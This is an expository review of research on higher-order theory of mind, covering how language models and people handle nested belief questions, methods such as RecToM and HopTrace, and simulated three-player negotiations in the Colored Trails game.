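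The tests also left out the strongest current models. GPT-6 Sol belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line, and the company introduced its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in the same month as the tests (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI released new versions of both in November, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at demanding tasks. You et al. did not test GPT-6 Astra or either of the new versions. They also did not test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) presents as a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra.

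### How people do on such questions

People find these questions very hard too. Many psychologists used to think that most adults could follow four or five nested mental states, based largely on stories like Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall's. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people could often get the right answer by following only part of the chain. They took a statement meant to test nine levels, about what Frank realised Betty wanted Brian to think, and shortened the chain from either end. Fourteen of the sixteen simpler statements this produced were false, as was the full statement.

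Wilson and colleagues then wrote new stories in which stopping partway would usually lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden, with his family around him, and goes indoors. The drawing moves behind a bush, under the car, onto a shelf in the living room and finally to Peter's bedroom, and different relatives know about different moves. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. They call this level five, which is also fifth-order in the numbering used here.

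In the first experiment, 66 people answered a level-five question about each of two old stories and two new ones. They chose from seven options and could reread the story while answering. They got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where random guessing would give 14%. Offering a $4 bonus for a perfect score made no significant difference.

A second experiment, with 60 other people and only the new stories, tested whether more help would improve scores. Half of them got no help and scored 15%. The researchers offered the other half £10 for a perfect score and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. These participants also answered easier questions that built up the chain one person at a time, starting from the innermost. They got 45% of the level-five questions right. Because the same people had the money, the time and the strategy, we can't tell which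 made the difference.

Even the new questions test fewer nested beliefs than they appear to. The one about the drawing has an effective order of three. Peter thinks the drawing is in his bedroom because he hid it there, and he thinks Mary thinks it is on the shelf because the two of them left it there. The three longer prefixes all have the same answer, the box, because he had earlier left it there with everyone around. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a person who stops at the third or fourth name will still be right, but they could not fix this without making the stories too long and complicated. The 17% may therefore still overstate how well people handle five nested beliefs.

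You et al. also ran a small pilot with people. Twenty members of a Chinese online survey panel read three HopToM stories and typed their answers. On the certified questions, they scored 58.3% at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They did much better on the fourth-order controls, where a shortcut was available, scoring 41.7%.

The participants could not reread the stories while answering, but the models had the full text in their input. People missed over 40% of the first-order questions, so memory probably accounted for a large share of their errors. GPT-6 Sol's higher score at fourth order is therefore poor evidence that it follows nested beliefs better than people do.

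These results weaken the case that negotiators need higher-order theory of mind, because people negotiate in groups even though most of them fail such questions without help. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may follow only part of the chain, which often gives the right answer but is unreliable when the full chain matters. They also suggest that people may build up a long chain gradually, as a situation unfolds or over repeated encounters. Written notes and several rounds of negotiation both allow for this. It would be unfair to expect a model to do in one step what people do with time and paper, which is another reason to give more weight to the scores with extended thinking.

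### What the measure leaves out

A question with a higher effective order is not always harder. At orders two to five, the four models averaged 32.5% on HopToM's certified questions and 40.3% on the controls, though the figure for controls covers only the narrative versions. That gap of about eight points is small compared with the fall of more than 50 points between first and fourth order. Something that both kinds of question share, such as the number of names or the complexity of the stories, must also make them difficult. However, the comparison probably understates how much effective order matters, because the fifth-order controls still depend on about three events on average.

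ExploreToM is further evidence that questions can be hard for other reasons. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 9% of the first-order questions right in one group of the paper's stories. It also did worse on questions where everyone in the story would give the same answer (37%) than on the rest (58%). Sclar and colleagues conclude that models often fail to track the facts of a story, apart from any difficulty with other people's beliefs. Their program selected stories because models failed on them, so these figures don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary text.

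*A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for this burden. It counts the changes a reader must follow to answer the question, and adds the irrelevant changes at a lower weight, because the reader must still work out that they are irrelevant. If all three buyers attend all five meetings, the effective order is one, but the reader must still track five prices. Across five tests, the measure rose with the error rates of older models such as GPT-4. However, five tests is a small sample, and Huang and colleagues did not try the measure on higher orders.

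A mathematical result also supports looking at events as well as names. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) treated theory of mind as the computational problem of deciding whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true, given a starting situation and a series of events. They proved that the general problem is intractable, even if the statement contains only one layer of belief. It becomes manageable, at any depth, if there are few events and each leaves few possibilities open about what happened. Van de Pol and colleagues note that depth may still be hard for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory. Their result concerns all the events in a story, whereas effective order counts only those that settle a layer.

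A model could exploit a pattern in HopToM's certified questions. The events behind successive prefixes run backward in time. In the example with five meetings, the order is the fourth meeting, the third, and then the first. A model that names an early location whenever the chain is long will sometimes be right by luck. You et al. think this may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher at fifth order than at fourth.

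They recommend varying the timing in future tests, but their own rule allows little variation. Under it, any event that settles what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks also settles what Ana thinks Ben thinks, so the latest event for the longer chain can't come after the latest event for the shorter one. The only exception is between what Ana thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks, because she can learn what Ben has heard without changing her own mind about the price.

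The measure also treats beliefs as all or nothing. A negotiator might think Ben probably expects a price of around 50, half believe the seller, or guess what Cho thinks from a long pause. You and colleagues leave uncertainty, degrees of trust and indirect cues to future work. Bluffs, which are common in bargaining, are awkward to encode even when beliefs are all or nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben together watch the seller tell Cho a price that they both know is false. Taken literally, the rule implies that Ana now thinks Ben believes the false price, because she knows he witnessed the announcement. Whoever encodes the story has to add another event to correct this.

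## Why models lose track of nested beliefs and what helps

### Answering for a shorter chain

A model's wrong answer to a nested question is often the right answer to a simpler one. In the story of the five meetings, Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks the price is 40. A model that leaves out Cho will answer 50, which is what Ana thinks Ben thinks the price is, and one that also leaves out Ben will answer 60, which is what Ana thinks it is.

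You et al. looked for this error in Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Both answered HopToM questions without extended thinking. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's matched the right answer for a shorter prefix of the chain. At second order, the models more often ignored the first person and gave the last person's own belief. Most of the children who failed Arslan et al.'s test made the same mistake, giving Murat's belief instead of Ayla's belief about it.

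The 75% and 50% are weaker evidence than they seem. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, which can each have a different answer. HopToM's multiple-choice version offers five wrong states of the object for each question. If three of those are answers to shorter prefixes, a model picking a wrong state at random would give a shorter prefix's answer 60% of the time. Gemma's 75% is above that figure, and Qwen3's 50% is below it.

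Accuracy by question type is more informative. Some of HopToM's certified questions still have the same answer as a simpler question. At second order and above, Gemma answered 64% of these correctly and Qwen3 answered 56%, while both models answered 10% of the other certified questions correctly.

### Finding the evidence behind an answer

You and colleagues also tested which part of the story each answer depended on. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a process called attention draws in information from earlier tokens. The test works by blocking some of that attention:

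1. Let the model answer, and note how probable it made that answer.
2. Run the same text again, but stop the question and answer from drawing on one paragraph of the story.
3. Note how probable the same answer is now.
4. Repeat with other paragraphs. If hiding one makes the answer much less probable, the answer depends on it.

The table shows the average effect in nats, a logarithmic unit. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, so a drop of 12.1 divides it by about 180,000.

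| Answer given | What the researchers hid | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paragraph that settles the full chain | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | All paragraphs that settle shorter prefixes | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Correct | The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Right for a shorter prefix | Paragraph that settles that prefix | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Right for a shorter prefix | Paragraph that settles the full chain | 0.01 | 0.13 |

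Gemma made 214 shorter-prefix errors and Qwen3 made 187. The paragraph that settles the shorter prefix had the largest effect on the answer in 81% of Gemma's errors and 90% of Qwen3's. In these cases the models used the wrong event, and the right one had almost no influence.

This is good evidence of which paragraphs the models used to answer, but weaker evidence of why they used them. If only one paragraph mentions a shelf, hiding that paragraph will make "shelf" improbable whatever the model's reason for using it. The small effects are also hard to interpret, because the researchers blocked attention only from the question and answer. Later paragraphs could still draw on the hidden one and pass its information along.

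In another experiment, You and colleagues took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name and copied the model's internal state at that name from one run into the other. Information about each person went directly from the name to the end of the prompt, with little sign that it passed through the other names. If a model computed Ana's view and then Ben's view within it, we might expect information to pass between their names. They caution that the models could still form nested beliefs in some way the experiment did not detect.

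### How models retrieve one person's belief

Researchers know more about how models answer first-order questions. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied two of Meta's Llama models and one Qwen model. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

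As the model reads, it tags Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first person, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. It stores Bob's tag and the bottle's tag at the word "beer". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model looks back for the drink stored with those two tags, which is the first drink. It then looks back again to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call these steps lookbacks.

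They tested this by copying internal states from a second story into the original. In the original, the first drink was beer and the right answer was the second drink, "coffee". In the second story, the right answer was the first drink, "tea". When they copied the state at the end of the prompt from a late stage of processing, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from a somewhat earlier stage, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original. The earlier state evidently indicated that the answer was the first drink but did not yet contain the word itself.

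If the story describes Bob as able to see what Carla does, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve Carla's information when answering a question about Bob. But every question in these experiments is first-order. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, all three models handled stories in which no character could see another, but none answered reliably when some could. The researchers therefore had no working mechanism to study in the case most like a three-party negotiation.

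Steele, Wen and Han (2026) present preliminary evidence about second-order beliefs in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In one small Qwen model, they found a part of the internal state that controls answers about what someone believes. It had 90% as much control over second-order answers as over first-order ones. This overlap is not surprising, because the two answers were the same in their questions. For example, if Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, a model asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks could ignore Anna and report what Ben thinks. In another Qwen model, they used stories in which the two answers differ and found that a separate part of the internal state selects the nested belief. They did not test third-order beliefs.

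Steele and colleagues also found that breaking the question into steps helped. When given a few examples, two Qwen models without instruction training answered 11% and 37% of second-order questions correctly. When the prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, they answered 99% and 100% correctly. Some of this gain may come from the models stating Ben's belief first, since that is already the answer.

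### RecToM

RecToM, the method from Lei and colleagues, breaks the problem into steps more thoroughly:

1. The model turns each sentence of the story into an event and lists the facts that the event makes true or false. A program adds these up to give the state of the world after each event.
2. The model decides which states and events the first person in the chain could observe. RecToM removes the events that this person missed. Where the person couldn't see the state of things, it carries forward what they last believed and updates it with anything they have learned since.
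3. RecToM does the same for the next person, starting from the first person's view instead of the full story, and so on down the chain.
4. The model answers as if the last view were reality.

In the story of the five meetings, Ana's view includes four of them. Ben's view within hers includes two of those four, and Cho's view within Ben's includes only the first, so the answer is 40.

Lei and colleagues prove that beliefs built this way obey KD45, a standard logic of belief with four rules:

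- K: if Ana believes that one thing implies another, and believes the one, she believes the other.
- D: Ana never believes both a statement and its opposite.
- 4: if Ana believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- 5: if Ana doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't.

K and D hold because each view is a consistent set of facts. The other two hold because rebuilding Ana's view from her own view gives the same view.

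The proof guarantees that the beliefs are coherent, but not that they are accurate. In one story, a branch falls from a tree and the text states that Leonardo doesn't notice. The model treated him as having seen it fall, so RecToM gave him a coherent set of beliefs that he does not hold.

The proof also treats any fact missing from a view as false. If Ana has heard nothing about a fourth buyer, RecToM models her as believing there isn't one, when she may not know. A buyer who is sure there are no more rivals will bid differently from one who is unsure.

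RecToM's accuracy depends on its running record of facts. When Lei and colleagues replaced the record with a plain list of the events each person had observed, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points when the model, rather than a program, updated the facts.

RecToM's perfect Hi-ToM scores are in dispute, but it also did well on FanToM, a test based on conversations that people join and leave. With GPT-5.4, it answered 97.5% of FanToM's first- and second-order questions correctly, compared with 88.0% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 91.4% and 83.0%. In some of the remaining errors, the model treated latecomers as having heard things said before they arrived.

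### HopTrace

HopTrace, from You and colleagues, uses a language model only to turn the story into a list of records, one for each relevant event, in a single call. Each record gives the price or location involved, who learned of it, who knew that they had learned of it, and whose own belief changed. A record can show that Murat saw Ayla hide the chocolate without her noticing, or that someone wrongly thinks a colleague was listening.

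A fixed program then answers the questions. For each prefix of the chain, it searches back from the end of the story for the latest record that supports that prefix. For Ana, Ben and Cho, the search runs back to the first meeting and returns 40. Only the search for the full chain determines the answer, while the searches for shorter prefixes add a trace that a person can check.

Working backward one person at a time gives the wrong answer, 45. Ana last heard a price at the fourth meeting, Ben's last meeting before that was the third, and Cho's last meeting before that was the second, where Cho heard 45. But Ben was not at the second meeting and, as far as Ana knows, is unaware that Cho heard that price.

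You et al. ran ablations on HopTrace, removing one part of the method at a time. Accuracy fell the most, by 39.9 points, when they replaced the separate searches with this kind of backward stepping. That left HopTrace at about 33% on HopToM's narrative questions, below the 40% that the same four models scored by answering directly. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when HopTrace recorded only who knew of each event, and not who knew that they knew.

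Having the language model do the search instead of the program lowered scores by 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well without the program, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The strongest models may therefore need good records more than they need a program to search them.

On a sample of 90 questions, HopTrace scored 73.1% with records written by the models and 100% with correct records, so the errors came from the records. The perfect score does not show that the program's rule correctly describes how people form beliefs, because You and colleagues used the same rule to work out the correct answers.

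The table compares the average accuracy of the four models on the certified narrative questions, without extended thinking.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

With HopTrace, accuracy no longer falls after second order. The program can search for a long chain as easily as a short one. The longest chains also depend on early events that everyone in the chain shared, and these may be easy to record. At second order, though, HopTrace gains only five points over step-by-step prompting and still gets a third of the questions wrong.

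HopTrace also uses far fewer calls and tokens. It answered nine questions per story with one call and about 4,200 tokens, while RecToM answered five with 32 calls and about 165,000 tokens. However, You and colleagues ran RecToM with prompts they had adapted, and it used about 33,000 tokens per question. In Lei and colleagues' own tests on Hi-ToM, it used 6,600 tokens per question with GPT-5.4 and 9,400 with Gemini 3 Flash. The stories and models differ, but a gap that large is a reason to doubt that the comparison shows RecToM at its best.

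These results qualify the premise that models which pass second-order tests fail higher-order ones. The premise may hold for a model answering alone but not for an agent that combines the same model with a simple program. A developer who wanted an agent to follow long belief chains could add such a program instead of waiting for a better model.

### Longer thinking and more training

A simpler remedy is to let the model think for longer. On HopToM, extended thinking alone gave about 60% accuracy at fourth and fifth order, well above RecToM or step-by-step prompting without it. HopTrace's accuracy also rose, to 83.2% and 85.8%, when the models thought at length before writing the records.

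Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found the opposite on Hi-ToM. The accuracy of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Most of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, were very long. Gong and colleagues concluded that long deliberation hurts on complex theory-of-mind questions and that moderate reasoning works better. However, two models without built-in reasoning scored 6 and 12 points higher when prompted to work step by step.

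Another possible explanation is the output limit. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at lengths between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly how much English text fits in 2,048 tokens, so the model may have run out of room before answering in many of these cases. If the limit also applied to o3, it would have hurt its results most at high effort. The conflicts in Hi-ToM's answer key are another reason for doubt, so You and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to current models.

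Longer thinking may help by making models more reliable at something they can already do. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that changes in wording disrupt reasoning models less than other models. They attribute reasoning models' gains on these tasks to this robustness rather than to a new form of reasoning about minds.

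Training can also help, at least at second order. Zhong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on OpenToM, a set of stories in which they had found no serious shortcuts. The model answered 46% of second-order questions correctly before training, 77% after training on the correct answers alone, and 88% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning its way to the right answer. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and OpenToM has no third-order questions.

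### What carries over to a live negotiation

In these tests, the model reads a full account of what happened, but a negotiator has only their own part of the record. An agent bidding for Ana would know about the first four meetings but not the fifth, where Ben and Cho heard a price of 55. Running HopTrace on that agent's records would give 50 as the price Ben believes.

That is a reasonable reading of Ana's evidence, but a good negotiator would also consider that Ben and Cho may have met without her. Neither method can represent that suspicion, because both keep a belief fixed until a recorded event changes it.

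Lies are a further problem. Suppose the seller tells Ana that someone has offered 65. In Lei and colleagues' prompt for Hi-ToM, a claim about an object's location replaces whatever the listener believed before. An agent that treated claims about offers the same way would conclude that Ana believes every bluff. A developer could write a different rule, but deciding whom to believe is a large part of negotiating. HopTrace leaves that decision to the model that writes the records. HopToM includes deception, but its stories contain enough information to work out who was fooled.

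Negotiation by email comes closer to the test conditions. The address lines show who received each message and who could see that they did. A blind copy is like Murat's view through the window, since the hidden recipient learns what the others were sent without their knowledge. An agent could record each message as it arrives, and a person could check the records later. But the address lines don't show who read a message, who believed it or who phoned whom afterwards.

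## What a third negotiator adds

A developer can give an agent a program that follows long belief chains, but this is worth doing only if negotiations depend on such chains. The argument's first premise is that negotiating in groups requires beliefs beyond second order. Groups contain far more of these beliefs than pairs do, but a negotiator may not gain anything by working them out. The best evidence on the gains comes from a board game in which two simulated players compete to trade with a third.

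### How many beliefs a group contains

With n people in a negotiation, a belief chain can start with any of them. Each later place in the chain can go to anyone except the person just named, which leaves n − 1 choices. The number of chains of length k is therefore

n(n − 1)ᵏ⁻¹

The formula leaves out chains in which somebody follows themselves, because what Ana thinks she thinks is simply what she thinks.

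| People | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 |

With two people, a chain can only alternate between them, so there are two chains at every order, one starting with Ana and one with Ben. The table counts the chains an outside adviser could ask about. A participant can ignore chains that start with their own name, which leaves (n − 1)ᵏ chains at order k. With five negotiators, that leaves each of them 16 chains at second order, 64 at third and 256 at fourth.

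This supports the premise less strongly than it seems to, because the formula counts questions and many of them have the same answer. If all five people attend every meeting, the answer to all 320 fourth-order questions is whatever was announced last.

Even when people meet separately, there are fewer different beliefs than the formula suggests. In the story of the five meetings, the answer depended only on which people were in the chain, not on their order. Five people can form ten pairs, so the 20 second-order chains have at most ten different answers. The 80 third-order chains have at most 20, one for each pair or trio. The 320 fourth-order chains have at most 25, and only five of those are new, one for each group of four.

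Secrets can increase the number of different nested beliefs again. Suppose Ana and Ben stand together and watch Cho open a letter with a new price in it, and Cho doesn't notice them. Under the rule that You and colleagues use, this determines what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks the price is, but not what Cho thinks Ana thinks it is, because Cho doesn't know that Ana saw the letter. The order of the names now matters, so the same group can have several different nested beliefs. A large group that negotiates openly may have fewer of them than three people who keep meeting in pairs without the third knowing.

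### Which tasks need which order

A negotiator can safely ignore most of these beliefs. The ones that matter determine what somebody does next. The table gives examples for Ana, who is negotiating with Ben and Cho. Wants and intentions count as layers, just as beliefs do.

| Ana wants to predict | She has to work out | Order |
|---|---|---|
| whether Cho will accept her offer | what Cho wants | first |
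| what Ben will offer Cho | what Ben thinks Cho wants | second |
| what Ben will offer Cho to beat her bid | what Ben thinks Ana thinks Cho wants | third |
| whether Cho will sign, if Cho signs only when expecting Ben to expect it | what Cho thinks Ben thinks Cho intends | third |

Predicting a rival's offer to someone else is the most ordinary task that needs a third party. If Ben wrongly thinks Cho cares most about early delivery, he will offer early delivery. His rival Ana could know exactly what Cho wants and still predict Ben's offer incorrectly, because she doesn't know what Ben believes about Cho.

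Joint projects can easily produce the case in the last row. Say the three firms are planning a shared warehouse. Ben will book the builders only if he expects Cho to sign, and signing is worthwhile for Cho only if Ben books them. So Cho will sign only if Cho thinks Ben expects it. Suppose Ben does expect Cho to sign, but Cho wrongly believes he doubts it. If Ana stops at second order, she will see that Ben expects Cho to sign and conclude that the deal is safe, but Cho will refuse to sign.

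Ana may be able to avoid this reasoning. She could ask Cho, or get Ben to announce in front of everyone that he has booked the builders. The order would drop to second if Ben were just going by how often Cho had signed such deals before, because he would not be thinking about Cho's intentions. But if Ben's confidence depended on what he thought Cho expected of him, the chain would get longer, and could in principle go on for ever.

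So some tasks in a group do require third-order beliefs, but examples can't show how much a negotiator loses by getting those beliefs wrong.

### Two bidders and a responder

Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and colleagues designed the game Colored Trails to study how people and computer agents make decisions in groups. Each player has a piece on a board of coloured tiles, a goal tile to reach and some coloured chips. To move to a neighbouring tile, a player must hand in a chip of that tile's colour. Players rarely have all the chips they need, so they trade.

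*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) describes a version with three simulated players. I will call the two bidders Ana and Ben, and the responder Cho. The board has 16 tiles, and each player starts with six chips. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, while a player who falls short loses 10 points for every remaining step. Leftover chips are worth nothing.

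Ana and Ben each propose one swap with Cho, without seeing the other's proposal. Cho accepts whichever swap brings Cho closer to the goal, picks at random if they are equally good, and refuses anything that would make Cho worse off. Then the game ends. All three players can see the whole board and everyone's goal and chips.

The bidders differ in how they reason. A ToM-k agent can reason about others up to order k and no further:

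- A ToM-0 bidder picks the chips that would take him closest to his goal, asks for those and leaves Cho the rest. He does not consider that Cho has a goal too.
- A ToM-1 bidder rules out swaps that Cho would refuse. He also tries to beat his rival's offer, which he predicts by assuming that the rival is a ToM-0 bidder.
- A ToM-2 bidder assumes that the rival is a ToM-1 bidder, who also thinks about what Cho wants and tries to predict the competing offer.

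Higher orders continue in the same way, with each bidder treating the rival as one order lower.

De Weerd and colleagues work through an example in which Ana is a ToM-2 bidder and Ben a ToM-1 bidder. Cho can already take three steps towards the goal without trading. Ben's preferred swap would take him all the way to his own goal but leave Cho only one step, so he knows that Cho would refuse it. He finds two compromises that are equally good for him and chooses the one that is better for Cho, which allows Cho five steps, because it is more likely to beat whatever Ana offers.

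Ana works this out and considers two replies. She can match Ben by offering Cho five steps as well. That would take her four steps closer to her goal, a gain of 40 points, but Cho would choose between two equally good offers at random, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20. She can also offer a swap that takes Cho all the way to the goal. Cho would certainly accept this, and Ana would move three steps closer and gain 30 points, so she makes this more generous offer.

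Ana's choice depends on her being right about Ben. Matching would be better if it had more than a 75% chance of success, since 0.75 × 40 = 30. If Ben were a ToM-0 bidder, he would ask for the chips that take him to his goal, and Cho would prefer Ana's matching offer. Ana could then have gained 40 points, so she would have given up at least 10 by being generous.

This example also shows a limit of effective order, which counts the events behind a belief. Everyone can see the whole board, so any chain of beliefs about who holds which chips has an effective order of one. Ana still needs second-order reasoning, because she has to predict a choice that Ben has not yet revealed. When talks are public, negotiators share the same beliefs about the facts but still have to predict what the others will do next.

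### Gains that shrink with each order

De Weerd and colleagues generated 10,000 random settings and tried every combination of orders of theory of mind from zero to four for the two bidders. They left out settings in which someone could reach their goal without trading.

Bidders with first-order theory of mind (ToM-1) scored much higher than those without theory of mind (ToM-0), whatever order of theory of mind their rival had. Second-order theory of mind added a much smaller gain, and only against rivals with some theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues found no significant benefit from third order or above.

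Against a ToM-0 rival, ToM-1 bidders did best. More sophisticated bidders did worse because, as Ana's example suggests, they expected stronger competition than they faced and conceded too much. The same problem arises in economists' level-k models, which classify players by how many steps ahead they reason.

The penalty was smaller for bidders who allowed for mistakes. De Weerd and colleagues ran the simulations twice, once with bidders who were sure their rival would make the best offer he could find and once with bidders who thought he would only tend towards better offers. The second group gained less from being exactly one order above their rival but did not score worse overall.

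In Colored Trails, a bidder who reasons more deeply usually offers Cho more and keeps less, which wins more trades but makes each one less valuable to the bidder. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that this is why third-order theory of mind brought no benefit there, although it had helped in their earlier simulations of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij report in *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information* that, in games with a single round of offers, second-order theory of mind is an advantage only when there are more than two players. This makes sense given how Cho behaves. If Ana were the only bidder, she would need to know only which swaps Cho would accept, which is a first-order question. With Ben also bidding, she has a reason to ask what he thinks Cho will accept. The result is good evidence that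 a third party can call for deeper reasoning, but the step is from first order to second, so it gives no reason to distrust a sound second-order test.

### When third order did help

Eight years later, the same researchers found a benefit from third-order theory of mind after all, in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022). They used a larger board with 25 tiles, gave each player four chips and made spare chips worth five points each. They also let the bidders in each group learn over 1,000 practice games before the one that counted, and averaged the results of 5,000 such runs.

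A ToM-0 bidder in this version records how often Cho has accepted each offer. If Cho accepted an offer 220 times out of 250, the bidder expects it to succeed 88% of the time. Bidders with theory of mind also track how well each order of reasoning predicts the rival, and can fall back on a lower order. As a result, sophisticated bidders no longer did worse than ToM-1 bidders against a ToM-0 rival when the board and goals stayed the same.

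Learning by trial and error worked well in those stable conditions. Against a ToM-0 rival, a ToM-0 bidder gained 14.8 points from negotiating and a ToM-1 bidder gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals all changed from game to game, the ToM-1 bidder gained 22.0 points and the ToM-0 rival gained nothing.

The last comparison probably overstates the value of first-order theory of mind. There are 5²⁵ possible boards, or about 300 quadrillion, so the ToM-0 bidder almost never sees the same one twice. It starts by assuming that Cho will accept anything, learns nothing that carries over to a new board, and keeps asking for all of Cho's chips in return for none. In their two-player simulations, de Weerd and colleagues had let ToM-0 agents generalise from the number of chips each side gave up. A three-player bidder that generalised this way would probably have scored well above zero.

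De Weerd and colleagues found further gains from second-order and third-order theory of mind in all three environments they tried, including one where only the goals changed, but none from fourth-order. The third-order gain cannot have been large in the stable environment, where theory of mind of any order raised a bidder's score by no more than about two points. Second-order reasoning tended to increase the three players' total score, while third-order reasoning only helped a bidder win trades that might have gone to the rival.

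An example board in the 2022 paper shows why second-order reasoning can help. Ben, a ToM-1 bidder, will offer Cho a swap worth 60 points to Cho. If Ana were a ToM-0 bidder, she would choose at random between an offer that leaves Cho 10 points worse off and one that gives Cho 55, and would lose to Ben either way. As a ToM-2 bidder, she predicts Ben's offer and matches it. She would gain 65 points from the swap and has an even chance of getting it, so her expected gain is 32.5. Outbidding Ben would guarantee the trade, but she would have to give up a chip she needs and would gain only 5 points. Her best reply here is to match, the opposite of the earlier example, so always being generous would serve her less well than predicting Ben's offer accurately.

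When both bidders reason this way, most of the benefit goes to Cho. With two ToM-0 bidders in the stable environment, each gained 15.0 points on average and Cho gained 21.4. With two ToM-2 bidders, each gained 14.4 and Cho gained 28.1. The 0.6-point drop in the bidders' gains could be due to chance, but they clearly did not benefit from both using ToM-2. Each still had a reason to keep using it, because a ToM-1 bidder would have done worse against a ToM-2 rival.

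In a shorter paper, *The effectiveness of higher-order theory of mind in negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij used a similar three-player game with a new board each time. They found gains from first- and second-order theory of mind but none from third-order. However, fourth-order bidders outscored lower-order ones when the rival could use second-order theory of mind. They call this surprising. It is also hard to explain, because in their model the best reply to a rival who reasons at second order is to reason at third.

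First-order and second-order reasoning can help in all three versions of the game, but the results for higher orders differ. Neither third-order nor fourth-order reasoning helped in one version, third-order but not fourth-order reasoning helped in another, and fourth-order but not third-order reasoning helped in the last. These inconsistent results suggest that any gain above second order is small and depends on details such as scoring and what the bidders can learn, though they do not show that it is always zero.

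### Hidden goals and human players

Each player in the three-player simulations knew what the others wanted, whereas in de Weerd and colleagues' two-player simulations, described earlier, each player knew only their own goal. The players took turns making offers until one accepted or walked away.

Under these rules, an offer reveals something about the person making it. If Ben asks for a black chip, he probably needs one. A ToM-1 agent uses this to narrow down where Ben's goal might be. A ToM-2 agent also takes into account what Ben can learn from its own offers when choosing them. In one example, it can make an offer that rules out five possible locations for its goal or one that rules out only two. The first offer helps Ben propose a swap that suits them both, while the second leaves him with more locations to consider.

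First-order theory of mind helped the agent that had it less. Two ToM-0 agents can each repeat the same demand until the talks fail. A ToM-1 agent prevents this by making concessions, but a ToM-0 partner that won't concede then takes the larger share. A ToM-2 agent usually gained more than a ToM-1 partner, and two ToM-2 agents split the gains fairly evenly.

So second-order reasoning can be valuable even between two negotiators if they have something to hide. This weakens the idea that the number of negotiators determines the order of reasoning they need. The published results of these simulations stop at second order, so they don't show whether third-order reasoning would help with hidden goals.

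De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each, eight against each of the ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents, with at most six offers per game. The students knew they would face different clients but not that the clients reasoned differently. They scored 60 points more than the ToM-0 agents and 50 points less than the ToM-1 agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the ToM-2 agents.

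The researchers then had a ToM-3 agent watch the games and judge which order of reasoning best matched each student's offers. The offers looked more like first-order or second-order reasoning than zero-order. They looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when the opponent was a ToM-2 agent, which suggests that people adapted within a few games. But a ToM-3 agent can only recognise reasoning up to second order, so the experiment cannot show that people stop at second order when they negotiate.

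The students also did not negotiate especially well. In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) report from the same experiment that none of the outcomes reached the Pareto frontier, although outcomes with ToM-2 agents tended to come closest. They suspect that the limit of 60 seconds per decision led to worse choices, even though the students ran out of time only four times.

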